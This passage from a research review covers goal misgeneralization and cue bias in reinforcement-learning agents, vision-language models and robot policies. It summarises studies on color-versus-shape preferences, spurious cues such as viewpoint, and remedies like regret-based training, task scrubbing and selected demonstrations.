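A person could then look at two pictures, each showing a high score under one of the candidate reward functions, and choose the intended function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of real rewards. The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that tried to maximize the average of the two candidates without a human choosing between them.

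| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Cycles at random between moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, because the ACE agent beat the simple rule by 16.20 percentage points and the ordinary agent beat it by 3.63. The improvement looks smaller in the raw success rates, since the simple rule already got the coin in over half the levels and the best ACE agent still missed it in more than a quarter. The researchers did not report how well an agent does when trained with real rewards on moved coins, so it's hard to tell how many of the remaining failures come from a wrong goal and how many from poor play.

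Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agents had practiced in levels with moved coins, and some of their improvement could come from that practice. But in one level, an ACE agent turned back for a coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, which is better evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it generates the candidates. This matters because the candidates are useful only if one is the intended goal. In CoinRun the obvious alternatives were the coin and the right-hand end, and ACE found both. In the yellow-line maze it would have to separate color from shape, and perhaps one color channel from another. The method also needs examples in which the goals lead to different behavior, but it doesn't need rewards for them, so it could be useful when a designer can collect new pictures but can't easily score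 what an agent does in them.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If a designer can generate levels and score them correctly, training can concentrate on the ones that reveal a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing them by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the agent gets. For a policy π in level θ, with expected reward *V*, regret is

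$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, so ordinary training does little to change it. Its regret is 0 in those 99 mazes and 1 in the remaining one. A program that selects mazes with high regret will keep choosing that one, where the agent scores 0 until it learns to go to the cheese.

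Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret in its worst levels. The researchers prove that if training comes within ε of this optimum, the policy's reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. A policy that loses a lot of reward by pursuing the proxy can't meet this condition. The proof applies when the agent can see the whole level, and a slightly weaker result holds when it can't.

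The experiments used three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, so the agent could learn to seek either the cheese or the dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned points. The researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy, from 0% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels that separated the two.

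Ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key worlds, but only about 1% in the dish world. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in another game. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the intended goal with 1%.

The simplest of these methods stores high-regret levels and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best achievable reward for each level, it succeeded in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

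In most games nobody knows the best possible reward, so the program has to estimate it. The researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a level. This worked poorly in the key world, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Most training levels there had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the revealing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, so its highest reward stayed low. The estimated regret was therefore small, and the program passed over the levels the agent needed.

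Langosco and colleagues had found the same misplaced goal in an earlier version of the game. Their agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Pictures of keys in the corner of the screen only showed how many the agent was carrying, but it occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them, apparently because they looked like keys.

Regret-based training can't help if no available level separates the goals. When training provided no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The designer must also be able to reward the agent correctly in these unusual levels. The experiments provide little evidence about color or shape, because the agents received grids of ones and zeros rather than pictures. But the method doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy in advance, so in principle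 it could also reveal that an agent was seeking yellow, if its levels included lines and gems in several colors.

### Atari agents that receive lists of objects

For some agents, a program first finds the objects on the screen and lists their properties, such as position and size. The agents use this list to choose their moves, so they never see colors or textures in a form that could mislead them. If appearance were the main source of wrong cues, these agents should cope well when a game changes.

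Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this on Atari games by editing each game's memory while it ran. Some edits changed the colors of objects, and others changed how the game worked, usually to make it easier. In one version of *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a road, all the cars stood still. In one version of *Kangaroo*, the dangerous monkeys and coconuts were gone.

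Color changes did not affect the object-based agents, but most gameplay changes made them perform much worse. The most robust kind, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of 15 games. Among agents that learned from pixels, even the most robust lost more than half of its performance in 10 games. People who had practiced the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved in 13 of the 15 altered games.

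The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison exaggerates how often agents fail. It's still evidence that removing one kind of cue can leave others in place. An object list protects an agent from color changes much as recoloring during training does, and both preserve any regularity in where things are and how they move.

In *Pong*, for example, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle is nearly always level with it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Delfosse and colleagues that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. The agent performed worse when the experimenters hid the opponent or stopped it from moving while the ball traveled toward the agent. Maps of which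 pixels influenced the agent had not revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

The CoinRun agent ran skillfully to the wrong place, whereas the Pong agent may still have been trying to return the ball but misjudged where it was. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the Pong agent's failure looks more like a loss of capability than a wrong goal. But both agents faced the same ambiguity, because two cues agreed throughout training, and both relied on the unintended one.

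As Dillies and colleagues point out, giving the agent an object list does not solve this problem. The list includes the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle, which remain almost perfectly correlated. Training against an opponent that sometimes stands still or moves the wrong way would break the correlation, just as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

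## Vision-language models shown a new category in the prompt

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Unlike the maze and CoinRun agents, it can learn a new category after training, from examples in its prompt. For instance, a user can show it a photograph of a green cube, call the cube a "dax", and ask whether an object in a second photograph is also a dax. The green cube is ambiguous in the same way as the yellow line, because "dax" could refer to its color or its shape.

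### How a fixed network learns from a prompt

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then processes patches and words as one sequence and computes a probability for each possible next word. The first photograph and the word "dax" are still in the input when the model answers the question about the second photograph, so they can change the answer without changing any weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

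The maze agent's biases affected which goal it learned during training. A vision-language model's weights are already fixed when it receives a prompt, and its biases affect how it interprets that prompt. A different prompt can therefore change the interpretation without retraining.

### Three tests of color against shape

In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude. They took new photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colors, so the models could not have seen them in training. The models received either the photographs or written descriptions such as "a red cube".

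In one test, a model received three objects of the same color and shape, all with the same invented name. It then had to say whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in color or only in shape. In another, a green cube was called a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube or a green sphere. In the last test, which used no names, the model picked the odd one out from a set such as two green cubes, a yellow cube and a green cylinder. Picking the cylinder meant it had grouped the objects by shape.

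The researchers scored each test by subtracting the share of choices based on color from the share based on shape. On average, the models leaned moderately toward shape, usually more with photographs than with text. The difference between photographs and text was statistically significant in all three models (*t* = 12.5, 2.4 and 8.8, each with 823 degrees of freedom), but its size varied widely. The usual conversion, *t*²/(*t*² + 823), implies that the format explained about 16%, 1% and 9% of the variation left after accounting for the type of test.

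The pattern also had exceptions. In the odd-one-out test, GPT-4o and Claude leaned more toward shape with text than with photographs, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude (*p* = 0.010, against 0.24 for GPT-4o). Gemini followed the pattern with four or more objects but reversed it with three, and the researchers found no explanation for this in its answers.

The order of the properties also affected the models' choices. They leaned more toward shape after "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after the same description with color first (*t* = 6.3, 12.1 and 9.2). Allen and colleagues suggest that the norms of conversation could explain this. A photograph shows an object's color whether or not it is relevant, but people tend to mention what is relevant and sometimes put the most informative adjective first. A model trained on human writing might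 therefore infer that the first property defines the category. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a general tendency to give more weight to earlier words would produce the same result. Telling the models that a computer had put the properties in random order could help separate the two explanations.

Word order could account for part of the difference between photographs and text, because "a red cube" names the color first. But the noun in that phrase names the shape, which might push the models toward shape instead.

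The subtraction also hides refusals. When the researchers varied the word order in the single-category test, Claude and GPT-4o scored zero because they refused to extend the name to any new object, not because color and shape were tied.

The researchers also showed Gemini examples that had the same shape but different colors, which is the prompt equivalent of recoloring a target during training. The learner that Kemp and colleagues described would take such examples as strong evidence that the name depends on shape. Gemini extended the name to shape matches somewhat more often, but its answers were noisy and inconsistent across conditions.

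### How much an object can change and keep its name

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared models with people. They generated pictures of 30 familiar things, 30 hybrids (such as a boar combined with a toaster) and 30 invented objects, and gave each an invented name, so a chair, for example, was called a "blomwich". They then altered each picture in 11 ways, such as removing parts, warping the outline or replacing the texture. They applied each kind of change in up to 20 steps of increasing strength, which produced 19,176 images in all.

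The models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each received a picture with a new name, then an altered version of the picture, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both pictures could have that name. Thirty people rated 80 pairs each, giving 2,400 judgments of 800 pairs.

The changes that mattered most were largely the same for people and models. Adding parts, removing parts and warping the shape all lowered ratings sharply, while a new texture had less effect. Rank correlations between people's and models' ratings ranged from 0.688 to 0.925, depending on the model and the kind of change.

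But a rank correlation doesn't measure how high the ratings are overall, and the models' ratings favored keeping the name much more than people's did. After ten steps of removing parts or warping the shape, people's average rating was below 3, which meant "somewhat disagree". Most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated invented objects two points lower than familiar ones, while the models rated the two almost the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of familiar kinds as having an identity that survives changes in appearance, whereas models mostly track visual similarity.

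Some of the models' leniency may be a tendency to agree. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it most often gave a rating of 3, but it rated 30% of the pairs a 6.

In a separate test, the models had to name the objects themselves. They used the invented name least often for familiar objects and most often for invented ones, so already having a word for an object seems to have made them less likely to use the new one. Children are similarly reluctant to accept a second name for something they can already name.

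These results are weaker evidence than Allen and colleagues' tests about whether models favor color or shape, because each series of pictures changed one property and the models never had to choose between a color match and a shape match. One step of removing parts may also be a bigger change than one step of shifting colors. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and judged 18 of them to be flawed.

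### Asking for shape or texture

A user can also tell a model which property to use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Geirhos and colleagues' blended pictures, in which shape and texture conflict. With a neutral question, most vision-language models had shape-bias scores between 0.53 and 0.74, and GPT-4V scored 0.48. All of these scores are higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's and lower than people's.

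The researchers then asked the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", and used another language model to search for more effective wording. The largest range they reported was for InternVL-Chat 1.1, whose score moved between 0.49 and 0.72 with little change in accuracy. Its score with a neutral prompt was 0.68, so the prompts shifted it much further toward texture than toward shape. The search used the same pictures as the final test, so the best prompts might work less well on new pictures.

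The limit does not seem to come from missing information. When the researchers altered the pictures instead of the prompt, the same model's score ranged from 0.06 with small shuffled patches to 0.92 with heavy noise. These changes partly destroyed one of the cues and reduced accuracy. People are also hard to steer completely. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, telling people to ignore shape lowered their score only from 0.96 to about 0.70.

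Changing the training data has had larger effects than prompting, although the comparison involves different networks.

| Change | Network | Shape bias over texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt asks for texture or for shape | InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 0.68 to 0.49 or 0.72 |
| Further training on ImageNet | CLIP, a network trained on captioned images | 0.60 to 0.32 |
| Stylized images in place of photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

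A prompt takes almost no effort to write and the user can reverse it at once, whereas retraining changes what the network does by default. Training on captions alone doesn't guarantee a preference for shape. The CLIP model in the table processes images with a transformer, but a version trained on captions with a ResNet-50 scored only about 0.21, almost the same as the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

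### Rules that models could state but did not follow

More recent models follow some instructions almost perfectly. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families on seven kinds of conflict. For example, a picture might show a cat on the left and a car on the right, or a dog with the word "boat" printed across it. Gemma-4-12B named the printed word in 6.6% of its answers when the question was neutral and in 98.7% when the prompt asked for the word.

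Prompting had little effect on other cues. In one test, the researchers put three different photographs into the red, green and blue channels of a single picture. All the models favored the green photograph, and prompts that asked for the red one changed the results by less than two percentage points. The researchers could not reliably decode this cue from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the language model had little usable information to select from. For the cues that prompts hardly affected, they also trained 32 extra inputs, called steering tokens, without changing the model's weights. With these tokens, two models named a chosen foreground or background object at least 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 68.4% with prompts. The tokens worked much less well for the red and blue photographs.

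Showing examples was far less effective than giving instructions. The prompt included five solved examples that all followed the same rule, such as "name the object at the top", but these almost never steered the models toward the intended cue. Examples that favored the top object made Gemma-4-E4B choose it less often, 4.6% of the time instead of 48.9%.

A model that can describe a category correctly may still fail to use it, even when the examples are unambiguous. When the researchers asked the models to explain examples in which the printed word was always correct, the models identified this rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations. However, they chose the printed word in only 3% to 35% of the test pictures.

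None of the seven conflicts set an object's color against its shape, so these results do not directly show whether Allen and colleagues' findings still hold. But they show that preferences can vary widely within a single model family. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the pictured object instead of the printed word 29.4% of the time, and one with 27 billion weights did so 96.5% of the time. Results from Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model of the same period may therefore be weak evidence about the color and shape preferences of current models.

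### From judging a category to acting on it

All these models answered questions about pictures. There appears to be no published test in which a vision-language model has to infer a new category from its prompt and then pursue a member of it when color and shape point to different objects.

Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, came close to this setup with an agent they trained by reward in a simulated room. The agent looked at three objects and received a name for each, such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent had to pick up the dax. The names changed in every episode, so the agent could not store them in its weights and had to use its memory of the episode.

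In a harder version, the agent had to pick up a different object of the same kind as the dax. It succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When its training included this kind of task, it succeeded 88% of the time with new categories. The agent was therefore acting on a category it had just inferred. However, objects of the same kind can resemble each other in several ways, and the experiment did not separate color from shape.

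Other experiments have some of the necessary parts. In *VIMA*, Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot arm prompts that defined words like "dax" and "blicket" with pictures, then used those words in an instruction. They measured how often the arm completed its tasks, but not which property it used to interpret a word. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a vision-language model builds scenes from items with different colors, shapes and orientations to discover a hidden rule, but then only states the rule. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) proposes, as a next step, a related experiment in which agents would learn how broadly a new word applies, then face choices where an object's appearance and its category point to different answers.

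The missing test would be simple to build from Allen and colleagues' blocks. An experimenter could show a model a green cube called a dax, then have the model control an agent in a room with a yellow cube and a green sphere and ask it to fetch a dax. The model's answers about photographs suggest that it would fetch the yellow cube, which has the same shape, but that is only a guess. The three-year-olds in Diesendruck and Bloom's study extended names by shape, yet showed no preference for shape when told simply to choose an object, and some models have explained a rule without following it. A preference in how a model interprets its prompt could matter for robots built on such models, since *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that the vision-language part selects the goal and a separate part controls the movement.

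## Robot policies choosing between objects

Robot designers often take a vision network already trained on photographs or captioned images and train a controller on its output. If the network's perceptual biases carried over to the controller, a designer could measure them on pictures and predict which object the robot would reach for. So far, the measurements that predict a robot's success mostly test whether the network can still locate an object in an unfamiliar picture. The robot's choice of object also depends heavily on what appeared together in its training demonstrations.

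### Predicting success from a pretrained network

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pretrained networks on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They froze each network and trained a small controller on its output to imitate ten demonstrations. Then they changed the lighting or textures, or added up to nine distracting objects, and measured how often the controller still succeeded. The best of the networks designed for robot control came seventh, and another of them fell from 39.86% success to 6.63%.

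The researchers looked for a property of the networks that would predict these results. In a vision transformer, attention weights determine how much each patch of the picture contributes to the network's summary of it. Burns and colleagues measured how well the region with high attention, *A*, matched the actual object, *B*, in a standard set of photographs:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the two regions cover 50 patches each and share 40, this Jaccard index is 40/60, or about 0.67. Transformers with a higher index succeeded more often under visual changes, and those with the highest index were also the most robust to increasing numbers of distracting objects.

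A network's bias toward shape over texture was a much poorer predictor of success. Across seven transformers, shape bias and success had little correlation. Across three ResNets the correlation was strong, but two unrelated measures would rank three networks in the same order one time in six by chance. One transformer, trained without labels by a method called DINO, did not have a high shape bias, although it is known for attention that separates objects well. A shape-bias score measures how a classifier uses a network's features, and a controller can learn to use the same features differently.

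The researchers also used 50 demonstrations to teach a real robot to pick up a screwdriver, then moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light. With a transformer whose attention separated objects well, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. It located the screwdriver reliably but often missed the right place to grip. With a transformer designed for control, it never succeeded because it could not locate the screwdriver. None of these experiments offered the robot two targets that each matched its training in a different way, so they measure robustness rather than preference.

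### From a cube to a sphere

An earlier experiment did change the target's shape. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train thousands of policies to move a simulated robot finger to a cube. A pretrained network first compressed each image into ten numbers. The policies trained on cubes in four colors, and the researchers then replaced the cube with a sphere.

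When the sphere had a familiar color, every policy came within 5 centimeters of it on average, and the mean score was 95%. That score measures how much of the distance the finger covered, not how often it reached the sphere. Color mattered more when it was also new to the pretrained network, with almost 70% of the policies coming within 5 centimeters on average.

The sphere was the only object the finger could go to, so this result doesn't show a preference for color over shape. A policy that had learned to approach any object would have done just as well. Also, the only objects in the network's pretraining data were cubes, so nothing in pretraining required it to represent shape.

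Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to estimate properties such as the cube's position from the ten numbers, then tested it on unfamiliar pictures. Its accuracy predicted how much reward the policies earned under similar changes, mostly because of how well it estimated the cube's position and rotation. Like the Jaccard index, this accuracy measures whether the network can still locate an object.

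### Why a robot can ignore its instruction

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Designers usually start from a vision-language model and fine-tune it on demonstrations, so the policy learns by imitation instead of from reward. The instruction should make the goal unambiguous if the policy uses it.

Often it has little reason to. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a demonstration contains many different pictures and movements but a single instruction. Once the arm is on its way to the cup, the picture alone shows what the task is. Let *V* be the picture, *L* the instruction and *A* the demonstrated movement. For a policy that learns to predict the probability of each movement, the most it can gain by using the instruction as well as the picture is

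$$I(A;L\mid V)=H(L\mid V)-H(L\mid V,A)\le H(L\mid V)$$

Here *H*(*L* | *V*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture. The inequality holds because the subtracted entropy can't be negative. If every scene in training came with only one instruction, *H*(*L* | *V*) is zero and a policy that ignores language loses nothing. If a scene came with one instruction in 99% of demonstrations and another in 1%, the policy loses at most 0.08 bits per movement. With two equally common instructions, it loses up to one bit.

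The scene and the instruction are then as hard to separate as "yellow" and "line-shaped" are in the maze. The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with little penalty, but it doesn't show which policies will.

### Color against the other words in an instruction

Even a policy that uses its instruction may rely on some of the words more than others. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, tested this with demonstrations in which two properties always occurred together. In one case, a simulated arm handled only red cubes, yellow spheres, blue cups, orange cars, green pyramids and black stars. After 300 demonstrations, the policy received an impossible instruction, such as "grasp the blue cup" when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. Its choice showed whether it was following the color (the star) or the type of object (the cup).

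The researchers did this for every pair among color, type of object, size, position and verb, with 400 test runs per pair. The score for a pair is

$$\frac{N_1-N_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the runs in which the policy followed each property. The table gives color's lead over the other four, in percentage points.

| Color's lead over | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T-N1.7 | X-VLA | Genie-Envisioner |
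| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of object | 57.3 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 31.0 | 22.2 |
| Size | 54.0 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 30.9 |
| Position | 38.6 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 36.5 |
| Verb | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 22.0 |

All six policies favored color over type of object, but by very different amounts. A lead of 57.3 points means that the policy followed color in about 79% of the runs that counted. The smallest lead over type of object, 17.5 points, means that the policy followed color in about 59% of them.

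Qi and colleagues rank the properties as color, type of object, position, verb and size, with OpenVLA-OFT as the main exception. Color's rank above the verb is doubtful for most of the policies. With 400 runs, the standard error of a score near zero is at least 5 points, so five of color's six leads over the verb could easily be chance. The verb tests also differed from the others, because the instruction was feasible and the researchers counted only the failures. A Gemini model sorted the videos of all these runs, and its labels matched those of human judges 88.7% of the time in a small check.

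The lead over type of object is harder to dismiss. It matches Scimeca and colleagues' result for image classifiers, although these policies started from pretrained models rather than random weights. It also goes against the moderate preference for shape that Allen and colleagues found in vision-language models. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the models were different and "type of object" involves more than shape. But the difference is a good reason not to predict a robot's choices from how a language model applies the word "dax" to new objects.

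### Following "red" to the upper object

A high success rate with a color word can also be misleading. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task with a red and a blue object, one above the other. The word "red" accompanied a downward movement in training, but the red object was on top in the test. The table shows how often three policies grasped the correct object.

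| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now on top) | "Blue" (now below) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Being-H0.5 followed "red" 95% of the time, but its other results suggest that this score overstates its grasp of color. The researchers conclude that it tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction. The color word still had some effect. If the policy always grasped one of the two objects, it took the upper one 95% of the time for "red" and 55% for "blue".

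GR00T-N1.6 scored 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was responding to the color words but reliably choosing the wrong object. It had apparently learned "red" as an instruction to move down.

Other policies had learned where each object used to be. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six policies almost always went to the requested object's old location. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location of the scene's original task. The three $\pi$ policies mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they were using the instruction to choose a remembered location,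 not an object.

### Viewpoints and backgrounds that contradict the instruction

A cue that isn't part of any object, such as the camera viewpoint, can also determine the goal. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. $\pi_0$ attempted the task paired with that viewpoint in training in 99% of runs, and $\pi_{0.5}$ did so in all runs. Neither policy ever completed the task it was instructed to do.

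The researchers also tested a real two-armed robot, which had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, purple cups went left and green cups went right. When the instruction contradicted the color, SmolVLA never followed the color, while SmolVLA-V1, a variant with an older vision-language model, followed it in 17.5% of runs. After the researchers added a blue towel to the background of the purple-cup demonstrations, SmolVLA followed the visual cues in 27.5% of runs and SmolVLA-V1 in 100%. The towel made the visual difference larger without making it more predictive, so the result fits Hermann and colleagues' findings about availability.

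These differences between policies show that the demonstrations alone don't determine the outcome. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with others, the policy's tendency to follow the viewpoint changed substantially. The vision-language model's general ability didn't predict this tendency, since Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best benchmark scores, produced a policy that often followed the viewpoint.

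A measurement inside the fine-tuned policy worked much better. The researchers recorded its internal activity *h* just before it chose a movement, in a situation where the instruction and the visual cue conflicted. They compared *h* with the average activity in two training situations, one with the same instruction ($c_{\text{task}}$) and one with the same visual cue ($c_{\text{cue}}$):

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

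A positive *m* means the activity is closer to the training situation with the same cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint, ranking by *m* gave nearly the same order as ranking by the actual rate of following the viewpoint (Kendall's τ = 0.83). A designer can calculate *m* without running the robot, but only after fine-tuning and only for a conflict the designer has thought to create.

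### The wrong object or a failed movement

A robot can have a low success rate even when it chooses the right goal. After the viewpoints were swapped, SmolVLA completed only 10% of its tasks but never went for the object that matched the viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues distinguished choosing the wrong object from failing to complete the task by recording where the gripper first closed and whether the robot finished. In one group of tasks with moved objects, SmolVLA closed on the requested object in 88.8% of attempts but completed none of them. In another group, it never closed on the requested object. The success rate was zero in both groups, but only the second group's result is evidence of a wrong target.

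A policy can also locate the right object and still go elsewhere. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the attention from an object's name shifted to the object's new place in the picture, even though the arm usually went to the old one. To find out why, the researchers separately blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the movement. By a stricter count than before, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64.

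So the policy was already using the object's new position, but the direct route pulled the arm toward the old one. Zhang and colleagues corrected the policy without retraining it, by amplifying the effect of the route that used the new position and subtracting that of the direct route. In the hardest group of tasks, the policy then reached the moved object in 52.6% of attempts instead of 22.0%, and completed 40.8% instead of 16.6%. It therefore already had the skill needed to pick up many of the moved objects. On the original tasks, success fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

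### Comparing the remedies

Qi and colleagues changed which demonstrations they collected, holding the weaker property fixed while varying the stronger one. For example, they showed buns of several colors in the same position. They also included combinations that put each color in more than one position, so color alone no longer identified the task.

Gerigk and colleagues kept the same demonstrations but changed the training. Their method, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to identify the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the policy learns to make this harder. This keeps the features shifting, so the instruction becomes a more consistent signal of the task. The features still contain the visual information after training, since a new classifier could identify the task from them.

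In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the features stable by training an encoder to give similar representations to versions of the same stretch of robot video with different viewpoints, backgrounds and cameras. The policy then learned to predict the encoder's representation of what would happen next and used that prediction to choose its movements.

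| Remedy | Test | Success | Runs that followed the misleading cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected demonstrations | GR00T-N1.7, real robot picking up buns | 47.9% to 64.6% | not measured |
| Task scrubbing | $\pi_0$, simulated, swapped viewpoints | 0% to 48% | 99% to 0% |
| Task scrubbing | $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated, swapped viewpoints | 0% to 28% | 100% to 28% |
| Task scrubbing | SmolVLA-V1, real robot, cup color and towel | 0% to 100% | 100% to 0% |
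| Stable features | Kim and colleagues' policy, simulated, swapped viewpoints | 0% to 58% | 73% to 5% |
| Stable features | the same design, real robot, swapped viewpoints | 29.7% to 80.2% | 47.2% to 0% |

The first row compares selected demonstrations with the same number chosen at random. The robot did better with 100 selected demonstrations (54.2%) than with 200 random ones. But when verb and size varied in simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 51% of the time with selected demonstrations and 68% with random ones.

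Task scrubbing produced the most striking single result, but it was also the least reliable method. With $\pi_{0.5}$ it worked for two of three seeds, while the third still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. Success under the original viewpoints also fell, from 66% to 45%. The researchers chose each policy's scrubbing strength partly based on success in the conflict tests, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A designer who doesn't know what conflict to expect couldn't tune it that way.

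Kim and colleagues have the best evidence about why their remedy works. A policy that predicted ordinary video features, which mix the task with the viewpoint, never succeeded after the swap and followed the viewpoint in 65% of runs. Training on the altered videos wasn't enough by itself either. In a separate test with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, a policy trained that way succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the full method. But the encoder learns to ignore only the kinds of change its designers chose to vary, as with recoloring in CoinRun.

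Another approach is to first train the movement-producing part of the policy without any language, and add instructions later. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a real robot trained this way succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, compared with 16 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Results from different research groups are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. When a simulated scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, Xu and colleagues recorded a success rate of at most 1% for $\pi_{0.5}$ in every group of tasks, while Zhang and colleagues recorded an average of 29.6%.

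Task scrubbing and stable features mainly address viewpoints and backgrounds, and neither study tested whether a robot would choose a target by its color or its shape. Of the three main remedies, researchers have tried only demonstration selection on that kind of conflict. In simulations where object color and type varied, it raised success by 10 percentage points over the next best selection method. Qi and colleagues did not repeat their test with impossible instructions afterward, so it is unclear whether the policies had stopped favoring color or had just become better at the task.
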